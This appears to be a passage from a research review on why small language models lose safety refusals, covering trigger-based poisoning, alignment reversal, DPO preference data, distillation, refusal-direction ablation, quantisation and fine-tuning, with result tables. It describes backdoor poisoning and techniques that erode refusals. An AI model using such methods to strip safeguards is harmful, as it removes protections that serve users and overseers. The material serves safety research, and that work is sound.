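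Producing gibberish is also a different failure from helping with a crime. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But this test used only one size of Llama, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether triggers planted in pretraining survive later safety training. The experiments therefore do not show that a large finished model is easier to corrupt through public web pages.

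### Reverting to earlier behaviour

Safety training can also lose its effect when someone trains the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to the amount of data in each training stage. Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space.

Under the theory's assumptions, if the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the safety dataset, a little new training worsens the model's fit to the safety data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The softer spring, which represents the smaller safety dataset, stretches more under the same force.

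To test the effect of size, researchers fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The larger models lost safety faster at first and more slowly afterwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory behind this experiment and repeats the finding about size.

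The larger Qwen models might have lost their safety behaviours faster because they were returning to habits from pretraining, as the theory holds, or because they learn faster from any new data, including unsafe examples. The theory's formula includes dataset sizes but not model size, so it does not predict the difference between the models by itself. Teaching each model an unrelated, harmless habit would help distinguish the two explanations. If the larger models learned that habit faster by the same margin, faster learning in general would be enough to explain their quicker loss of safety.

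In a second experiment, which held size fixed, Ji and colleagues took versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same safe and unsafe training. The versions with more pretraining lost their safe behaviour faster at first. Developers often train current small models on far more text than their size would normally call for. These models might therefore lose their safe behaviour as easily as larger ones, although three checkpoints from one model family are weak evidence for that.

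A model can also resist poisoning or reversal without being safe to begin with. A small model may learn less from bad examples but already comply with many harmful requests, as TinyLlama does.

### Same size, different post-training

Other experiments hold size fixed and vary the training. Wang and colleagues compared small models that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had a DPO stage. They report that the extra stage made models 10% to 40% less robust in most cases. The table shows attack success rates in percent for three pairs, before and after DPO.

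| Model | Direct request | GCG | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6 → 45.7 | 12.9 → 50.0 | 65.7 → 80.0 | 47.1 → 47.1 | 41.7 → 60.5 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4 → 60.0 | 67.1 → 65.7 | 38.6 → 70.0 | 37.1 → 48.6 | 53.3 → 62.7 |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4 → 51.4 | 68.6 → 72.9 | 35.7 → 67.1 | 44.3 → 32.9 | 55.7 → 62.7 |

The success rate rose in 30 of 36 comparisons across these pairs and all twelve forms of request, but by 10 points or more in only 18. With 70 questions per test, MiniCPM-2B's 27-point rise on direct requests is well beyond chance, but H2O-Danube2's 10-point rise is not.

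For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

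Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless but alarming-sounding question 60% of the time and answers it helpfully 20% of the time. The training data mark the helpful answer as better. In the table, β = 0.1 and each kind of reply counts as a single answer.

| | Helpful answer | Refusal | Other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.589 |
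| Unintended result | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.608 |

Training on this pair is meant to make the model refuse harmless questions less often. But the same weights also produce refusals to harmful questions. If the data contain many pairs like this one and few in which refusing is the preferred answer, the model can also become less likely to refuse requests it should decline.

The last row shows another weakness. Both answers have become less likely, but the loss has fallen because the refusal's probability dropped by a larger proportion. The formula does not control where the probability taken from them goes, so some of it may go to replies that nobody rated.

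The same loss can strengthen refusals if the preferred answers to harmful prompts are refusals. DPO also made the small OLMo models less toxic in Li and colleagues' experiment. The preference data is therefore a more likely cause of the damage than the method.

Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They noticed that models with the extra stage often began by refusing and then complied, and they suspect that preference data aimed at general helpfulness weakened the refusals.

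That explanation fits MiniCPM-2B better than H2O-Danube-1.8B. MiniCPM-2B complied with far more direct requests after DPO, as we would expect if it had lost refusals. H2O-Danube-1.8B complied with about as many direct requests as before, and its compliance rose most under the SimpleAdaptive attack. DPO may instead have made that model better at following the instructions in the attack's long template.

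These model pairs are public checkpoints, so developers may have changed other details between the two versions, and Wang and colleagues caution against strict causal claims. A more controlled test would start from one fine-tuned model and run DPO twice, once with only helpfulness preference pairs and once with added pairs in which the preferred response refuses a harmful prompt.

Their test of adversarial training is better controlled, because they trained the models themselves. They trained three weak models, with 500 million, 1.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to resist SimpleAdaptive. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10% with no change in model size. SimpleAdaptive stopped working altogether, and the average success rate of PAIR, the rewriting attack, fell from 81% to 21%.

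These models could therefore learn to resist many attacks despite their small size, and their original weakness came largely from what their developers had left out of training. Crescendo, the many-turn attack, worked almost as well as before, so the models are unlikely to have merely learned to refuse everything. But an attacker could still get past the new training by approaching the subject gradually.

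## Distillation: what a student model keeps of its teacher's refusals

Adversarial training of three weak models showed that small models can learn to refuse when developers train them to. But many small models get much of their behaviour through distillation, by imitating a larger model on prompts that the developer chose for reasons other than teaching refusal. A student trained this way can fail to learn its teacher's refusals and can also lose refusals it already had.

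### Learning from answers and from probabilities

Distillation starts with a set of prompts. In the simpler version, the teacher answers each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the saved text. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write that answer. This version needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher is a proprietary model.

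The other version uses the probability p that the teacher gives to every possible next token v. At each position, the student minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its own probabilities are from the teacher's:

loss = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the teacher begins a reply with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, while the student's probabilities are 40% and 60%. The KL loss is 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 0.18. If the student is instead trained on a saved answer that begins with "Sorry", the loss is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92, and nothing in that answer shows that the teacher might have complied. Averaged over many sampled answers, both losses are lowest for the same student, but the teacher's probabilities provide more information per prompt.

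### Why harmless prompts do not teach refusal

Both losses cover only the training prompts. If none of those prompts is harmful, a student that would comply with every harmful request can score as well as one that would refuse them all.

The student's behaviour on harmful requests then depends on what it had learned earlier. A pretrained model without safety training has few refusals to lose and gains none. A model that already refuses can get worse, because the same weights handle harmless and harmful requests. A toy model with two adjustable numbers illustrates this:

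P(refuse) = σ(b + w × h)

Here h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, b is the model's general reluctance to answer, and w is how strongly it reacts to a harmful request. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The values below are invented.

| | b | w | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | −2 | 5 | 12% | 95% |
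| After harmless prompts only | −5 | 5 | 1% | 50% |
| After adding harmful prompts that the teacher refuses | −5 | 8 | 1% | 95% |

Training on harmless prompts lowers b, because the teacher answers them all. It cannot change w, because h is zero in every example. A real model has enough weights to keep harmful and harmless requests apart, but nothing in the loss makes it do so.

### Distilling on ordinary tasks

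*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three students that had already received safety training. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from the dataset's reference answers and half from the KL divergence.

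They trained each student in two formats. One used the model's chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The other used the same text without the markers. They then ran the safety tests on every student in the chat format. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
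|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The chat template made the loss worse in all six rows. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are tied to the template's markers, because it learned to refuse in conversations that contained them. Training on thousands of helpful answers that follow the same markers could weaken that link.

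Much of the damage does not seem specific to distillation. When the researchers fine-tuned the students on the reference answers in the chat format, without a teacher, Qwen's rates (41.7% and 31.9%) and Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench (53.2%) were about as high as after distillation. But on HarmBench, Llama and Gemma had lower rates without a teacher, at 22.5% and 13.3%.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their test of mixed formats only weakly supports this. Llama's HarmBench rate was 39.8% when both student and teacher used the chat template and 29.8% when neither did, but 13.4% when only the student used it and 11.4% when only the teacher did. The damage therefore appeared when the formats matched. Mismatched formats may have made the teacher's probabilities harder to learn from, so the student changed less.

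The paper also measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were in each model's internal activity. In Gemma, this gap shrank from 369 to 176 after distillation with the chat template, but only to 356 after distillation on plain text. Llama did not fit the pattern, because its HarmBench failures more than doubled after plain-text distillation even though its gap was as wide as before. A model can therefore still distinguish harmful prompts internally and comply with them.

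Training on plain text only partly fixes the problem. It raised Llama's usefulness score on ordinary questions from 19.8 to 24.8, while training with the chat template raised it to 29.0. It also protected the students mainly when the test used the chat template. Without the template's markers, SORRY-Bench success rates rose by 13 to 21 percentage points after plain-text distillation, and anyone who downloads a model can leave the markers out.

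### A safe teacher with less safe students

Adding harmful prompts to the training data should help if the teacher refuses them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of their test prompts. They collected its replies to about 28,000 attack prompts in ten languages, fine-tuned three students on those replies, and tested the students on 3,150 other prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

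| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students did worse after training on the full set. Repeated runs confirmed this for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's change was small and could be due to chance.

The teacher's replies explain part of the result. A language model classified only 57.2% of them as simple refusals and another 33.1% as "boundary" replies, in which o1-mini gave a careful answer on a sensitive subject, for example by discussing controversial history or steering a role-play away from harm. In the toy model, an answered request that looks harmful lowers w. A student that copies such replies may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher would stop.

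Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, and roughly halved Gemma's failure rate compared with the full set. The simple refusals were also a much smaller set, so training on a random subset of the same size would have been a useful check. The test contains only harmful prompts, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. Mathematical ability fell with both sets. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the replies and to 61.5% with simple refusals.

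Qwen became less safe partly because it became more fluent. Before distillation, 87% of its replies in Swahili were unusable. Afterwards, that share fell by about 10 points and the share of unsafe replies rose by about the same amount, although the training prompts included no Swahili.

### How much of a teacher's weakness carries over

A teacher model with weakened refusals can weaken its student's refusals even when every training prompt is harmless. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter teachers by subtracting a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts, from the teachers' internal activity. They then trained unmodified copies of the same models on the weakened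 teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts.

The transfer ratio compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher:

ratio = (student of weakened teacher − student of intact teacher) / (weakened teacher − intact teacher)

Each term is an attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and 1 means the student lost as much as the teacher. For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61.

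| Strength of weakening | Llama 2 teacher (%) | Qwen2.5 teacher (%) | Llama 2 student (%) | Qwen2.5 student (%) | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teacher lost refusals. Smaller size cannot explain these losses, because the students were the same size as their teachers.

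The cause could be something visible in the answers, such as fewer warnings, or a subtler statistical pattern. König and colleagues propose weakening the teacher in random directions as a control, which would show whether the damage depends on the refusal direction or follows from any disturbance. They also cite earlier evidence that this kind of transfer may fail when teacher and student come from different base models.

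The students in the first row of the table learned from an intact copy of themselves and kept almost all their refusals, although their training prompts were as harmless as those in the experiment by Budathoki and colleagues. One likely reason is that a model barely has to change to reproduce its own writing.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of its output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that R1 was trained by reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documented no such training for these student models.

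The teacher was not especially safe either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an unsafe rate above 20% for the model on its own and around 10% with an external risk-control system. Distillation trains the student on the teacher's text but does not carry over the risk-control system.

Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen-based student complied with 27.1% of direct requests at 1.5 billion parameters and 51.4% at 7 billion. With 70 questions, the 24-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the larger student probably did comply more often. It also had the highest rate of harmful compliance in the audit of 21 models.

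Two other 1.5-billion-parameter students from the same teacher family, STAR1 and RealSafe, had training data that included reasoning about safety. Across the twelve forms of request, the average attack success rate was 6.7% for STAR1 and 1.6% for RealSafe, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's own student. Their low rates could partly reflect over-refusal.

The claim that distillation made the DeepSeek students less safe than their starting models is harder to check. Wang and colleagues name Qwen2.5-Math as the starting point, but the Qwen models in their main results are general chat models with different training. Even a loose comparison with those chat models gives mixed results. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student complied with more direct requests than most of them, but its average compliance across all twelve forms of request was lower than any of theirs.

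In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a survey of 32 open models, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek's students were consistently less safe than their base models. Their scoring makes the comparison uneven because it counts a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final answer is harmful, which gives a student that reasons aloud one more chance to fail than a chat model that answers directly. The scoring rule cannot explain the whole difference, since the three safest models in the survey also reason.

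*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six of the student models in Chinese and found them 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, but somewhat less likely to give harmful responses.

These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek's distillation did not give its students reliable refusals, and that a little safety data would have helped greatly. Whether distillation also removed existing refusals depends on the starting model, and a maths model may have had few to lose.

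Deniz and colleagues report a much larger loss, with robustness falling from 56.9 to 2.6 between two distilled versions of the same architecture. However, their score measures whether the model still gets the right answer on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence after small changes in wording, so it is poor evidence about refusals.

### Refusals that hang on the first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied what determines whether a DeepSeek student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, refuses a prompt. They gave it harmful and borderline prompts and selected those it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on its chain of thought. They then kept the beginning of a chain, had the model write the rest ten times, and repeated this with one more sentence of the chain kept each time. In many cases, the first sentence determined whether the model refused.

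In one prompt, the researchers asked the model how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards. Its compliance score averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they made it begin with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same openings had similar effects on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student (1.00 and 0.13), which suggests that both students learned this behaviour from their teacher.

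The first wording presents the crime as the model's own problem to solve, and the second presents it as a request from someone else. This difference may help explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that nearly all the Qwen students' reasoning began with a version of "I need to figure out". One exception is another first-person opening, about how to "educate someone" on the crime, which scored only 0.18 on the Llama student.

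OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason about written safety rules, moved towards its decision more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled students may copy reasoning that has "the form of deliberation without its full function". A student learns which sentences usually follow others, but the loss doesn't measure whether the reasoning leads to a good decision.

That remains a suggestion, because the two models differ in size as well as training, and the analysis covered 32 prompts per model, selected for their unstable outcomes. The researchers also did not test whether R1 depends on its opening sentence in the same way.

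### Repairs and what they cost

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the first phase, the teacher receives 10,000 harmful questions, each with a written policy for that kind of harm, and writes out its reasoning and an answer to each. A guard model discards harmful answers, and the student trains on the rest without seeing the policies.

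The student then reasons about almost every prompt, which is slow on a phone, so a second phase teaches it when to skip this step. The researchers find disguised requests that fooled the original student and have the teacher supply reasoning for 1,500 of them. They mix these with 1,000 plain harmful requests, which the student should refuse at once, and 1,750 ordinary tasks, which it should answer at once.

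The table compares EASE with two alternatives on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Refusal training uses the final answers without reasoning, and deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason about safety every time. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Training | WildJailbreak success (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens per HellaSwag answer | Tokens per WildJailbreak answer |
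|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8 | 63.8 | 29 | 666 |
| Refusal training | 23.3 | 63.0 | 30 | 310 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.7 | 62.7 | 317 | 542 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 64.3 | 31 | 367 |

EASE was the safest of the four on WildJailbreak and added almost no overhead on ordinary tasks. The student reasoned on about 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts and on none of the general prompts. Its maths answers were 16% longer than the original model's.

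The safety figures may somewhat overstate the student's safety. Llama Guard 3 filtered the training answers and also judged the tests, so the student learned from examples that its judge had already approved. The second phase also took its disguised requests from WildJailbreak's own training set. On DAN, a separate collection of jailbreaks, deliberative alignment did slightly better on this model (2.2% against 3.5%). The general tasks barely measure over-refusal, since exam questions and maths problems rarely sound dangerous.

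Several other repairs train the student on its own outputs, which should disturb its existing abilities less. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. Its method balanced safety and reasoning better than distillation from an external teacher. The gains were largest for small models, at 8.85 points for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B.

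Related methods try to make this training cheaper or more precise:

- *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers the student towards refusing, saves the safety reasoning that it writes, and trains it on that text. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than training on fresh samples throughout, in much less time and with comparable reasoning.
- *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher steered so strongly that it refuses nearly everything, including 805 harmless instructions. The student learned to refuse harmful requests without picking up the over-refusal.
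- *EOPSA* (2026) found that about 8% of the tokens carried 80% of the training signal, and trains only on tokens that matter for safety, such as the point where a reply turns into a refusal.

### Small size or missing safety data

Students lose refusals mostly because their safety data is missing or badly chosen. At 1.5 billion parameters, adding safety reasoning to the data cut the average attack success rate by at least three quarters. Larger students without it did no better, and one attack mentioned earlier worked more often on DeepSeek's students as model size increased from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

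Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on larger students. The share of unsafe answers rose by 8.4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 for Qwen3 14B. Gemma 2 2B had lost the most safety in the original experiment, but its small size is only one possible reason, because the larger Gemma also lost far more than the larger Qwen.

Distillation does not have to produce a student with weak refusals. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger model and skipped reinforcement learning, yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the model refused more readily than DeepSeek's distilled students.

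Size still affects which teacher works best. Shi and colleagues compared six teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The best was the 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which beat both the 32-billion version and R1. They suggest that a small model cannot follow the reasoning of a much stronger one. A 7-billion teacher was too weak because it sometimes complied with the harmful questions. The comparison used one student and 250 test prompts, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

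The winning teacher came from one of the three least safe families in the survey by Li and colleagues. It taught refusal well because Shi and colleagues gave it written policies and discarded its harmful answers. A developer can therefore produce a safer student without a very safe teacher if the training examples clearly show what to refuse and why.

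## Quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning of a finished model

Distillation trains a new model, but people also alter finished ones. They round the weights to save memory (quantisation), remove some of them (pruning), or train the model further for a special job (fine-tuning). The original and altered versions share a developer and release date, so any difference in refusals between them must come from the change or from chance.

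A model's weights usually take up 16 bits each, and quantisation rounds them to fit in fewer. An 8-bit weight can have 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. If a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.30, a weight of 0.117 becomes about 0.1165 at 8 bits and 0.100 at 4 bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, on the assumption that they matter least.

### Conflicting results on quantisation

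Wang and colleagues found that quantisation made small Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to attack, mainly with nonsense suffixes. The best method, AWQ, cut the average attack success rate by 15.9%. This is probably a relative reduction, because the 14% they report for a related technique matches a fall from 43.8% to 37.6%. If so, the rate for Qwen2.5 would have fallen by six or seven percentage points. Yi and colleagues also saw no clear loss of safety in quantised versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

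*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found far worse results with AWQ and a similar method, GPTQ, both at 4 bits. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 62 and 68 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B, by 23 and 21 in Llama-3.2-3B, and by 16 and 12 in Mistral 7B. One measure of the quality of ordinary answers rose in the smallest model and fell by less than 2 points in the others, so a developer who checked only quality could have missed the drop in refusals.

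Bit width explains part of the disagreement. Kadadekar also tested GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. At 4 bits or more, the GGUF versions never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to the study's automated judge. The largest change was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 points at 2 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that moderate quantisation can help against jailbreaks while excessive quantisation hurts. The quantisation method also matters, since AWQ and GPTQ did much more damage than GGUF at about the same bit width.

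*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) compared 24 settings and found that a method's effect depended on the model.

### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether refusals change because of the particular rounding errors or because any disturbance of that size would change them. The quantised model has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors. Kaya also built models with the errors reversed (W − E), shuffled, or replaced by random noise of the same size.

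The table shows the change in compliance with harmful requests, in percentage points. In the Qwen test, the model continued a reply that already began by complying. In the Llama test, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
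| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| A 4-bit GGUF format | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Ordinary rounding made Qwen less safe and Llama more resistant. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the particular pattern of errors mattered. When the rounding errors were reversed, neither model showed a statistically significant change, but each result differed clearly from the result for the original errors. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

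The 4-bit version of Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance did not come from better judgement.

Two people who quantise the same model can get opposite results. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B each refused plain harmful requests over 20 percentage points less often than the original model. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ version showed no significant change, and the GPTQ version complied with jailbreaks 5.2 percentage points less often. The difference in prompts may account for some of the gap.

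Calibration data may have a larger effect. AWQ and GPTQ run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights, so different samples produce different errors. *Q-resafe* (2025) treats the choice of calibration data as a safety risk and tests sets ranging from ordinary useful text to harmful questions with harmful answers.

Some conversions fail, and the results from them are weak evidence about quantisation in general. Kaya excluded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because it could barely predict normal text. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, although Yi and colleagues did not have this problem with the same methods on the same model.

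Kaya found no significant change in compliance at 8 bits after correcting for the number of tests. Depending on the model, the judge still gave 3% to 10% of prompts a different label, but about as many answers became harmful as became safe.

Quantising the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text a model has already read, also saves memory. It does not change the weights but can still affect refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its ability to predict text hardly changed.

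### Refusals lost and gained

Counting only the refusals that disappear makes compression look more harmful than it is. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 harmful prompts before and after quantisation and pruning. They conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards, especially in models under 4 billion parameters.

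Their results don't support the first part of that conclusion. They report how many prompts changed between refusal and compliance in either direction, and how many of those changed from refusal to compliance. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of refusals gained. Each cell below shows refusals lost, then gained.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% of weights pruned | 20% of weights pruned |
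|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2, 10 | 5, 16 | 9, 11 | 14, 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8, 4 | 10, 12 | 9, 9 | 10, 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 4, 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 6, 2 | 9, 9 | 7, 7 | 7, 5 |

Quantised to 4 bits, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. With a fifth of their weights pruned, they lost 44 and gained 40. Llama-3.2-1B gained a net 11 refusals at 4 bits in this test, whereas it lost most of its refusals in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions.

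The second part of the conclusion has some support, because Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini changed their answers more often than most of the larger models. But Gemma 2 2B was among the steadiest of the six models and the larger Mistral 7B was not, so developer or training seems to matter as well as size.

All these figures are rough because a program counted refusals by searching the first 64 tokens of each reply for terms such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous".

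A simple model explains why answers can change in both directions. Suppose a language model refuses when an internal score m is above zero, and quantisation changes the score to m + e. An error of −0.5 would leave a refusal with m = 2 in place but reverse one with m = 0.2. If the errors are symmetric around zero, and as many prompts start just below zero as just above it, the language model gains about as many refusals as it loses. If most errors have the same sign, the overall refusal rate changes. Small models may change more answers because more of their scores start close to zero, although none of these experiments measured that directly across a range of sizes.

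### Small models that stop making sense

Compression can also damage a small model so badly that its compliant replies are hard to tell from nonsense. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. For the smaller model, it also counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

| Version | Qwen3-4B complies (%) | Qwen3-1.7B complies (%) | Qwen3-1.7B incoherent (%) |
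|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 bits | 13.3 | 59.8 | 3.8 |
| AWQ | 11.0 | 60.2 | 7.6 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 19.0 | 77.6 | 42.0 |

Plain 4-bit rounding raised measured compliance by 21 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the smaller model lost its refusals more easily, because the judge may have counted incoherent replies as compliance. If it counted all of them, only 35.6% of the smaller model's replies were both coherent and compliant after rounding, compared with at least 53.6% before rounding. Useful harmful answers could therefore have become rarer.

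The model had also lost much of its general ability. It solved 41.5% of a set of programming problems before quantisation and 9.2% afterwards. A user would probably notice this damage and choose another version, whereas the failures in Kadadekar's study occurred in models that still answered ordinary questions normally.

The 4-billion-parameter model stayed coherent, but it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%. Its 4-point rise on SORRY-Bench could be due to chance, since the test used only 300 prompts.

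*MOMAT* (2026) also found a difference by size. On two sets of questions, quantisation raised the attack success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters by 4.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and lowered that of a model with 13 billion by 0.7 and 2.0 points. The second set has only 100 questions, so the changes on it amount to three questions for the smaller model and two for the larger.

### Further training

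Fine-tuning changes a model more selectively than rounding its weights does, because it adjusts them to fit the new data. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken their refusals. Later work found that distillation on harmless prompts also weakened refusals in several small models.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on answers in a particular style made it more vulnerable to jailbreaks in the same style. Adding a small amount of safety data in matching styles preserved more of the safety of all three models tested.

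Nakao and Takemoto's hospital robot survey included 14 pairs of models, each with a general model and a version trained further on medical material. The medical versions had violation rates 3.4 points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 improved, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

The models changed in both directions, which the average does not show. UltraMedical, a set of medical models built on Llama, consistently had fewer violations than the originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had more. Most of the developers were trying to improve medical performance, so any effect on refusals was probably accidental.

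After medical training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma became less safe and the 27-billion-parameter version became safer. This fits the idea that small models lose refusals more easily, but the comparison includes only one original and one fine-tuned model at each size. The larger version was text-only, so the two may have had different medical training.

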